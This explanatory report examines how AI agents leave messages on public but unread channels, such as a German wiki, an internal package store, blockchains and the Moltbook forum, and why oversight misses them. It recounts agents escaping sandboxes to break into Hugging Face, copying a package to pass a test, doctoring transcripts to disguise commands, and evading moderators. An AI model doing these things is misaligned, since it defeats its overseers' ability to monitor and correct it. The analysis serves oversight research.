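# Public but Unwatched Channels: How AI Agents Can Escape Oversight in Plain View

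## What makes a channel public but unwatched

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. As agents work, they leave traces such as files, edits to web pages, database entries and requests to servers. Some of these traces are messages that other agents later find and use, and some of those messages are in places where people could read them but don't. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes one such place, an old German wiki where agents calling themselves OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts that any visitor could read.

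A channel is any place where one agent can leave something that another agent or a person can later read. It is public but unwatched when somebody who might oversee the agents could read its contents, but no such person does. The more familiar worry is about AI systems that hide what they do, which requires them to evade whoever is looking. On an unwatched channel, an agent can write in plain English and still go unnoticed.

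### Agents, runs and the records they leave

The developer is the company that builds an AI model. Other companies and private users often run agents built on the model, but in the main cases of 2026, OpenAI both built the model and ran the agents, which it used for training and testing. The host is whoever operates the site or store where an agent leaves traces. The developer and the host see different things. Chan points out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the company running an agent tends to have access to all of its inputs and outputs, while a website or tool provider sees only the requests it receives.

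A run is one agent's attempt at one task, and its transcript is the record of that attempt. Developers start many runs at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one set of experiments, which OpenAI began on 8 July 2026, launched tens of thousands of agents. The three investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

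Developers commonly confine agents to sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses while limiting what code it can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. The isolation is rarely complete, because agents need outside resources to work. For instance, OpenAI let its agents install software packages from a store it hosted internally.

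A log is a stored record of activity on a system. Chan recommends logging what agents do because people may recognise harm only when they review the activity long afterwards. Monitoring, by contrast, means that a person or program checks activity as it happens and can interrupt it.

Much of the monitoring in these cases covers text that the models write for themselves. Current models usually work through a problem in words before acting, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking this text, usually with a second model. One OpenAI agent, tasked with recreating a software package, broke into the test setup and copied the original. Its chain of thought included the lines "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." Nobody could have learned that from the finished answer alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,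 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a now common arrangement in which a language model reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, alongside traditional security monitoring. Some misbehaviour still gets through. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, presents the method as promising but imperfect, like every other known form of oversight.

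### Four conditions for overseeing a message

Taylor and colleagues take oversight to mean tracking what agents do while they are in use and understanding what happened after an incident. For a single message that one agent leaves for another, this comes down to four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Something records the message.
2. An overseer can reach the record.
3. Somebody reads it, or has a program read it.
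4. Somebody understands what it means and acts.

In a hypothetical case, an accounting firm sets forty agents to work on forty clients' books. Each agent has its own sandbox, but they all share a folder for temporary files. One agent lacks a table of exchange rates, so it saves a text file in the folder that says, "Need March rates. Put them here if you have them." A second agent lists the folder's contents, finds the file and adds its own rates, which are wrong. Other agents copy them, and by evening eleven sets of accounts contain the same error.

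The first condition holds here as long as the files stay in the folder. If the server had emptied the folder every hour, the note would have done its damage and then been deleted. Real channels also lose material. The German wiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters, and another site the agents used saves only those of more than 100, so Von Arx and colleagues could not recover a few of the deleted pages.

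A record can also mislead even if it survives. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to doctor their own transcripts, and that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had succeeded in some places, always on a small scale. The agents made one command appear to run while another ran in its place. OpenAI states in its technical report on the same incident that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings may be right, since an unaltered log can contain a command that only served to disguise the real one.

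Access to the note depends on who the overseer is. The accounting firm's system administrator can open the folder, but the clients whose books are wrong cannot. Similarly, in the wiki case, Von Arx's team could read everything that survived on the wiki but none of the agents' chains of thought, which stayed inside OpenAI. The team expected the chains of thought to hold much better evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

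In the example nobody opens the folder, because people seldom look through temporary files. The nearest real counterpart is a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company has since estimated that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little too favorable, because OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors for its review. Even so, the estimate is based on text that OpenAI could have read all along.

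The error still spreads if the administrator opens the folder but closes it again, thinking a colleague might have written the note. It also spreads if the administrator recognises the note as an agent's work but reports it to a team that sees no harm in agents sharing exchange rates. Chan notes more generally that information alone does not reduce risk, since people also need a process for using it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise ties the value of detection to the automated safeguards or human review it triggers.

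In one example from OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged network scanning inside the research environment on 27 June 2026. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the package store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Outsiders have faced a different problem after finding agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers who searched public websites for such activity could read the agents' posts, but for most of the newly found sites they could not tell who had been running the agents. They therefore had no obvious company to alert.

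Secrecy breaks the second condition when an agent puts its message where no overseer has access, or the fourth when it writes in a code that no overseer understands. Inattention breaks the third condition, or leaves the fourth unmet when somebody glances at a message and moves on. Both can end in a message that nobody acts on, but one can tell them apart by asking what a competent person with an hour to spare would have made of it. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when OpenAI's agents passed messages in July by creating directories in the package store and writing the messages into the directory names. That is an odd place for a message, but a person who listed the directories would have seen words, many of them ordinary English, so the case is mostly one of inattention.

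Plain writing that nobody reads may turn out to be a problem particular to the mid-2020s, because models' written reasoning may become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing anything down, so monitors may have less to read. It also reports that later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains, which could make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI's researchers call these measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise finds that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening.

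### Ledgers, wikis and shared storage

The channels in the known cases fall into three kinds, and they differ mainly in who could have been reading.

A public ledger is a database that many computers hold in identical copies. Blockchains, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, are the main example. Anyone who pays the fee can add an entry, which may include a little text or data, and anyone can read it. Entries are almost impossible to delete. The first two conditions therefore hold almost by design. But a public ledger has no moderator and no owner whose job includes reading it, and it receives an enormous number of entries.

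Anyone can usually read forums and wikis, and many keep a history of edits, but a moderator can delete pages and block users. The host is also the person most likely to notice something strange, if the site still has an active one. People had edited the German wiki only 20 times in the previous decade. Text-sharing sites, where a user pastes some text and gets a link to it, are similar but have even less supervision. Some pages become channels, or at least leaks, even though nobody built them for writing. Fortune (2026) described a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that listed the web addresses visitors had requested. Agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries for crime data, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could see.

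Shared storage covers common folders, file stores and package stores such as the one OpenAI hosted. OpenAI's package store was open only to its agents and to staff with the right access, so no journalist or volunteer could have found the messages there. It still counts as an unwatched channel because the people responsible for the agents could have read it, and that is the kind of openness that matters for oversight. The store could serve as a channel because, as Wijk and colleagues explain, the software did not separate one user's activity from another's. Agents in different sandboxes could therefore see each other installing packages before any of them had left a note.

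### Openness is not permission

A channel can be open to readers even if agents were not meant to write there. According to Von Arx and colleagues' best reconstruction, the agents on the German wiki were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and they found a way to use their read access to write. The agents inside OpenAI did not need a workaround at first. The company had given them shared credentials for installing packages, and in May they used those credentials to leave notes for one another. They exploited no flaw in the software, but OpenAI had not intended the credentials to be used that way. OpenAI does train its agents to communicate when it gives them a tool for doing so, so an exchange between agents is not in itself a sign of trouble.

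An overseer can recognise a forbidden message only if they both see it and know the rule it breaks. A wiki's moderator sees a page full of odd text but has no way of knowing that a developer had forbidden its agents to post. The developer knows the rule but has no particular reason to visit an obscure German wiki.

### The claim and what would count against it

This section examines the claim that reading what was already readable would have prevented some failures of oversight. Material was "already readable" if someone responsible for the agents or the site could access it without breaking a code, gaining new rights or setting up new recording. For a developer, this includes its own agents' chains of thought. "Prevented" includes stopping a harm partway. Because the claim is only about some failures, a single sound case would establish it. It is more useful to ask how many failures it covers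 and whose reading would have helped, leaving aside for now what the reading would require.

Anyone defending the claim has to show, in each case, that the record existed before the harm, that someone with the power to intervene had access to it, and that reading it would have led that person to act in time. The last step is the hardest. The decision of 27 June is the best evidence against the claim, since responders had read enough to identify an agent message board and the run still went on. An internal OpenAI team had also seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled its package store outage in early July did not recognize the significance of all this. That may well be true, but it describes a failure to pass on and weigh what colleagues had seen, and it isn't clear that more reading would have fixed that.

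Evidence of effective concealment would also count against the claim. If the harmful messages turned out to be encrypted, or on servers that only the agents could reach, paying more attention would not have helped. According to Fortune (2026), agents on the wiki did try to hide from the people limiting their communications, but they did so after those people had caught them, and their earlier posts had been open to read. Within OpenAI, the agents seem to have aimed their tampering at the automated graders that scored the tasks, and the company found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

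The claim would also be much weaker if watching a channel merely drove agents to another. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. That page was as public as the ones it replaced, so a reader could have followed. Evidence that watched agents tend to move to places their overseers cannot read would weaken the claim far more. To find such evidence, researchers would have to track the same agents before and after someone began to intervene.

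## Early cases: bots on public ledgers and on Wikipedia

Public records of what software was doing went unread well before language models could act as agents. In the clearest example, which hardly involves bots, engineers built a set of public logs for people to watch, and for a year and a half those logs held evidence of a mistake that the company concerned had missed.

### Certificate Transparency and the 1.1.1.1 certificates

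When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that identifies it. A certification authority signs the file and is supposed to check that whoever requests it controls the address named in it. Browsers and other programs accept certificates from every authority on a built-in list, so one careless or hacked authority can vouch for an impostor. In 2011 somebody hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities publish the certificates they issue. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs some of these logs.

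The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but cannot change or remove them undetected. This depends on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a piece of data. If the data changes, so does its hash. The log's software hashes each certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top, about thirty for a billion certificates, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The technical standard, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9162*, also uses the tree to prove that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, which an operator who had deleted an entry could not do.

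Log operators don't check whether a certificate should exist. They add a wrongly issued certificate just like a proper one, and it keeps working until somebody objects. The standard leaves that to anyone who wants to do it. Certificate Transparency, the project behind the logs, counts more than 2.5 billion certificates logged since 2013, so in practice site owners rely on monitors, services that search the logs and alert subscribers when a certificate for their address appears.

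Cloudflare runs a free service at 1.1.1.1, its best-known address, that translates website names into numeric addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare. Fina said they were internal tests and that somebody had entered the wrong address. The certificate that Cloudflare reproduces names a fictional company in Zagreb, TEST D.D. Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour, but a certificate from May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months. Revoked certificates stay in the public logs, so anyone who searched them for 1.1.1.1 from February 2024 onwards could have found the problem.

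Nobody raised it publicly until 1 September 2025, when a post appeared on the discussion site Hacker News. Cloudflare then received two reports through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws, and its staff misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) told a Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Cloudflare's team picked up a mailing-list report at 10:59 UTC that day and declared an incident 69 minutes later. Fina had revoked all the certificates by the following morning.

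Cloudflare did not notice sooner, even though it sells its customers alerts about this kind of error. "We failed three times," the company wrote. Its monitoring system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had not built good enough filters, and it manages too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand. It had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because they were so noisy.

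This is about as strong a case as one could find for the claim that reading an available record would have prevented a failure of oversight. Cloudflare had access to the record, and its staff acted quickly once they understood it. No victim is known. To impersonate the service, an attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a target whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept traffic between the target and the service. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, though it could not rule it out. It also called the detection lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate is in the logs, but most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 do not, so Fina's certificates would have worked with those programs even if Fina had never published them.

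The logs do have many readers. *Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, 2022) studied bots that follow the logs and visit the websites listed there. Its *Artifact Appendix* records over 1.5 million requests from these bots, sent from 31,898 IP addresses. But a bot looking for new websites has no reason to check whether a certificate is legitimate, and usually only the website's owner knows.

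Owners who pay for a monitor can still miss things. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* compared the results of six outside monitors over 52 days, using 8.26 million certificates, and found 14 potential flaws in how the monitors were designed or built. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) argues that owners can't realistically run a powerful monitor of their own, so they need a way to hold the hired one to account. It proposes that monitors issue receipts for the certificates they see, which would expose a monitor that deliberately ignored a bad certificate. Getting the receipts reliably to the right owner remains an open problem.

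### Trading bots on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs small programs called smart contracts. Some of these programs are exchanges where people swap digital tokens without handing their money to a company. Prices on different exchanges drift apart, and people mistype their orders. A bot that spots a resulting price gap can buy and sell within a single transaction and keep the difference.

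Several bots usually spot the same price gap, and only the first transaction to go through makes the money. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) covers a period when operators called miners assembled transactions into blocks and decided their order. Each transaction offered a fee, and miners generally put the highest offer first. A bot could replace its own waiting transaction by resending it with the same serial number and a higher fee. Waiting transactions travel across the network in the open, so each bot could see its rivals' offers and top them. Daian and colleagues named these contests priority gas auctions, because "gas" is Ethereum's term for the computing work that the fees pay for.

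One auction began on 15 November 2018, after somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. Two bots competed to fill the order, sending a total of 85 bids in less than fourteen seconds. The winning bid, sent after 4.9 seconds, brought in about $267 for a fee of about $5, and the loser paid roughly $1.50 for its failed attempt. Both bots kept bidding for another nine seconds. By then the trade was already gone, and one bot was offering 66 times the winning price.

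Almost none of this bidding survives on the blockchain, because the network discards replaced bids. Someone reading the ledger afterwards would find the winner's transaction and the loser's single failed one, but no sign of the other 83 bids. To see the auctions, Daian and colleagues modified the software that Ethereum's computers run so that it saved waiting transactions. They ran it on six computers in different parts of the world for nine months and collected more than 708 million observations of suspected trading bots. The bids therefore met the second of the four conditions for overseeing a message, since anyone on the network could receive them, but failed the first unless somebody had arranged in advance to record them.

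The researchers put the total above $6 million, which is a lower bound because they counted only trades that were certain to make money, on a handful of exchanges. Most of these opportunities had a single taker. Across nearly 139,000 such trades, the typical bot kept 65% of the revenue after fees, and a few bots dominated for long periods.

Some of the same researchers had described the trade in a blog post in August 2017, partly as a warning, and estimated that a bot could earn about $2,500 a day. The publicity brought in many more readers, but they came to join the trade. Most of the profitable bots the researchers later observed started up shortly after the post. The researchers' own test bot, which had won 58% of the opportunities it tried for, soon lost out to the newcomers.

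People who lost money to bots could read the ledger too. Public websites let visitors look up a blockchain address and comment on it, and Daian and colleagues found comments asking a bot to return money lost through typing errors. One commenter said they were a single parent, and another said they were a student who might have to sell a car. The researchers could not verify these stories. Still, the comments show that people could identify the bot that took their money and read every step of how it did so, but could complain only to its anonymous owner.

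### AI agents on public ledgers

The bots of 2018 followed fixed strategies. Since 2025, several companies have promoted blockchains as a way for AI agents to buy data and computing power for themselves. The most widely used system is a protocol called x402. When an agent requests something from a website, the site responds with a price, and the agent signs a payment in a digital token, usually one pegged to the dollar. A third company, called the facilitator, records the payment on the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

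*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far. It covers every x402 payment the researchers could identify on Base, a blockchain linked to Ethereum, over 280 days ending in June 2026. The 136.7 million payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

Enthusiasts had taken such counts as proof that an economy of agents had arrived. Ling and colleagues tested this by tracing where each wallet's money came from and where it went. In one example a single funder put in $10,000 and supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets then made 31.6 million payments to one central address, which sent 98% of its takings back to the funder. The researchers sorted all the payments by what the trail could prove:

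| What the trail shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet paying itself, or a closed loop that no money leaves | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Payment within a linked group of wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Payment to someone outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

The middle row may include some real business, such as a company settling accounts among its own customers' agents. Even so, Ling and colleagues could say only that genuine independent trade was between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount they could show had reached a service they could name. Reproducing the whole count would cost about $356,000 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

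A harder problem is that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. Investigators usually spot fake trading by its regular timing and identical amounts, but a real agent paying a tenth of a cent per request produces the same pattern. So there is no reliable figure for how many AI agents transact on public ledgers or how much they spend. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) also measured x402 payments on Base and counted 11.6 million payments worth $639,000, about a twelfth of Ling's count and less than 2% of the value. The two studies used different lists of facilitators, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

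Registration counts are also unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an agent's identity on a blockchain and leave feedback about it. By 13 May 2026, people had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file listing a service to contact. The share of reviewers who behaved like fake accounts under common control ranged from 59% to 91%.

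In these studies, the regular readers of the ledgers are analytics services such as Allium and x402scan, which label and count the payments. Academic researchers came later, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) notes that they had lacked even a structured public dataset of the early registrations. None of these readers is responsible for the agents. Anyone looking on Base for a message between agents would have to search nearly half a million x402 payments a day, most of which probably mean nothing.

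### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article and requires bots to edit from their own accounts, so it is one of the few places where outsiders can study years of interactions between automated programs. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) searched roughly the first ten years of thirteen language editions for reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's work by restoring an earlier version of an article.

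Bots on the English edition had each reverted other bots 105 times on average, while human editors had each reverted other people an average of 3 times. However, bots make far more edits than people, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Among pairs of English bots where one had reverted the other, 46% had at least one revert in return, compared with 9% of human pairs. Bots typically took about a month to respond, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues described these exchanges as sterile fights and suspected that they happened because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate.

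The press reported the finding widely, and it surprised two researchers who had edited Wikipedia for over a decade. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, collected a larger set of reverts from seven language editions up to 2016 and examined what the bots had been doing. Xqbot and DarknessBot, a pair that the press had presented as enemies, were updating redirects after people renamed articles. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around a dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Within five hours Xqbot updated an older title to redirect readers to the new one. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. By the usual measure DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job.

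In March 2013 a bot named Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks. Those edits had added links between language editions, and Wikipedia had just moved such links to a central database. Addbot's owner had applied to the Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee that reviews each proposed task, which discussed and approved the plan within two days.

To see how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by the short description attached to each edit and checked random samples by hand. Of nearly 562,000 bot-on-bot reverts in articles, 94% were not followed by a revert in return on the same page. About 96% came from fixing redirects or links between language editions. They estimated that at most 4% were real conflicts, and their more confident estimate was around 0.5%.

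This answers most of the original claim, though the two teams measured slightly different things. Tsvetkova's team counted whether two bots had ever reverted each other anywhere on the site, while Geiger and Halfaker counted whether they had done so on the same page. Two bots that each tidy thousands of pages are almost bound to undo each other's work somewhere, so that is weak evidence that they are at odds. Tsvetkova's team had also noted that most of the disagreement involved links between languages and had probably ended by the time they wrote. Geiger and Halfaker had both worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so they were not wholly detached, but they published their code and samples for others to check.

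They also found some real conflicts between bots. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot kept adding links in a long form to a list of mathematical topics, and FrescoBot kept shortening them. They reverted each other 41 times on a public page before anybody noticed. The developer fixed the problem once someone mentioned it. In July 2016, a faulty bot, CyberBot II, began deleting references that it was supposed to repair, and another bot kept restoring them. Together they made 396 reverts across fifteen pages. CyberBot II labelled its deletions "Rescuing 1 sources", so a person skimming the descriptions would have thought the bot was helping.

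A count of traffic between bots is therefore not enough to tell whether anything is wrong. Addbot's enormous total came from approved maintenance, while Mathbot's 41 reverts were a fault. A huge total of x402 payments, meanwhile, may reflect very little trade. For both Wikipedia and x402, researchers learned what the numbers meant only by following individual programs and finding out who ran them and why.

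### Money and duty

People read these records mainly when they had money at stake or a duty to look. Ethereum's trading bots watched one another's bids because they could lose a trade by being a second late. On Wikipedia, the Bot Approvals Group exists to review bots, and developers who ignore complaints can lose permission to run theirs. Wikipedians had already spotted and settled every real conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found, although Mathbot's took them two and a half years.

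Cloudflare doesn't fit this pattern well. It had a commercial reason to watch for certificates in its own name and the tools to do it, but it relied on outsiders to point them out. People with a stake in a public record are more likely to read it, but having a stake doesn't guarantee that they will read it or help. A trading bot that finds someone's typing error can profit by exploiting it first, and a company promoting payments between agents gains more from a high payment count than from checking what the count includes.

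## Moltbook, an agent forum with a human audience (early 2026)

People can also read a public record out of curiosity. In late January 2026 Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit whose rules let only AI agents post, comment and vote. People could read all of it, and journalists and researchers began reading within days. Most of them had no money at stake and no duty to look. Despite reading a great deal of it, they still disagree about how much the agents wrote without a person prompting them.

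### How the site worked and grew

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers to handle files, messages and other chores. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an agent joins. Its owner gives it a file from the site with instructions to add Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw runs through every thirty minutes by default. Each time, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X.

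Moltbook's operators could change what thousands of agents did by editing a file. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the site's instructions and found six changes in forty days. Limits on how often agents could post took effect immediately, and a redesign of the heartbeat file at the start of March halved the number of daily posts. Agents ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it was listed as an explicit step.

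Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, counted 429 posts on the site before the surge of 30 January, 8,000 by the end of that day and 44,411 a day later. Registrations grew even faster but were a less reliable measure of growth. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had left its whole database open to anyone, and that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited registrations, so a short script could have added a million more.

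By March, the site claimed 2.8 million agents, of which owners had verified just under 200,000, according to Tom's Guide (*Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*). Verification shows only that a person claimed the account, not that an AI writes its posts. Counts of active accounts are much closer to the verified figure. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had posted by 9 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October to cover more than 4 million posts, puts the number of active agents at about 185,000.

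Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported that Meta was hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr and had not disclosed the price. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents.

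### Collecting posts without taking part

Researchers mostly watched Moltbook by passive collection, in which a program downloads posts, comments and profiles through the site's public interface and never posts anything. For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) used an account created only for downloading. Other teams used the Moltbook Observatory Archive, a public dataset of daily snapshots. Neither approach takes many people. Holtz, working alone with help from an AI agent, had a draft ready about two weeks after the site opened.

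Passive collection doesn't disturb what it measures, but it captures only what the site makes available. Holtz could retrieve at most 1,000 comments per post, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler missed some replies deep in long threads. More importantly, outsiders couldn't see what an owner had told an agent to do, or the agent's reasoning before it posted. The posts are also an imperfect record, because anyone could edit any post without logging in until the site fixed the flaw on 1 February. Wiz changed one to prove it.

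### What the agents posted

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) is the study that deals most with safety. It covers 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the archive over nine days, ending on 5 February. Safety-related themes appeared in 28.7% of posts, but these themes included consciousness, ethics and defence against attacks, as well as harmful behaviour. The measure was probably too broad, since it also classed 74% of the discussion in the site's sport community as safety-related. Anti-human posts made up 0.47% of the total and pro-human posts 9.92%.

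Zhang and colleagues also ran a narrower search for attacks, such as attempts to talk other agents out of their safety rules. They report that attack posts scored six times as high as ordinary ones on average, and conclude that the site's ranking amplified them. This finding is shaky because, by a rough calculation, the four highest-scoring posts supply about half or more of all the points attack posts received. Each of the four had between about 586,000 and 731,000 points, although the dataset includes only 27,269 agents. One post the researchers describe included working code for casting fifty votes at once. The averages may therefore reflect faked votes more than what agents like to read.

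Jiang and colleagues sorted posts by topic. Two people labelled 381 posts by hand, and a language model that agreed with them about 92% of the time labelled the rest. Socialising accounted for 32% of posts, abstract opinions for 20%, technology for 12% and the agents' own identity for 11%. The model rated 73% of all posts as safe; the share was highest in technology, at 93%, and lowest in politics, at 40%. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used different methods on 122,438 posts and found a similar mix, with identity, tools, markets and security among the main themes.

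The agents rarely held conversations. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Several teams also measured reciprocity, the share of links between accounts that run both ways, as when two agents have each responded to the other. On human platforms, reciprocity is usually between 20% and 60%.

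| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 4.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Holtz's higher figure comes from the first few days, when the site was much smaller and the same accounts were more likely to meet again. All three figures are consistent with agents replying to whatever is at the top of the feed and then moving on.

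A few accounts produced a large part of the text. Jiang and colleagues found one agent that published 4,535 nearly identical posts less than ten seconds apart, about a tenth of their dataset. Zhang and colleagues found the same message for minting a digital token posted 2,411 times under 136 names. They judged that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or matching hours of activity.

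### Autonomous agents and people using them

In its first week, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness, call for an end to humanity and found a religion about a lobster, Crustafarianism. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of these posts, though many readers took them as signs of what agents do when people leave them alone.

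Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an agent prompted by a person posts whenever that person tells it to. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours scores more than 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of active agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9% were ambiguous.

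"Active" here means having posted at least five times. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had done so, and the method does not cover the other 82%.

An agent can also post at uneven intervals without human involvement. One that wakes every half hour and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time would score about 0.95, close to the human-influenced class. An agent interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how owners keep their agents' posts fresh, described itself as posting "not on a schedule". An agent's account of its own habits is weak evidence, but the site's instructions did let agents decide at each check whether to post.

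Interruptions cause a bigger problem. Moltbook went offline after the database leak, for 44 hours by Li's count. Li reports excluding gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention excluding this one. If it was included, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the entire two weeks, except during the outage, would score just above 1.0 and count as human-influenced. Li found that 39.3% of accounts looked autonomous when considering only 7–10 February, after the site had returned. Li attributes the lower overall figure partly to irregularity that shows only over longer periods. That is reasonable, but the outage may have caused some of the irregularity.

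Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the timing of posts and comments from the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study, and 99 were irregular. Yet these accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster, and the busiest had taken 58,995 actions, so people were not typing them by hand. Someone may have written a script, but then irregular timing is a sign of the script running in bursts rather than of a person prompting an agent.

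Li's main test of the method was the restart. The site had cancelled every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, and takes this to mean that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere, Li gives a conflicting explanation for a high autonomous share in the days after the restart, saying that heartbeat-driven agents came back before their owners re-engaged. The start and end times Li gives for the outage are also nearly 68 hours apart, not 44. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

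Other researchers have reached quite different estimates. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) puts the share of active posters with some human steering at only 15–20%, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. Zhang and colleagues inferred that people were running most agents interactively, because activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. But OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, and an agent stops when the owner closes the laptop for the night, so autonomous agents could produce a similar pattern. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) notes that its researchers did not check whether all the accounts were non-human. None of these studies had a set of posts whose origin was known, so there is no good estimate of the autonomous share.

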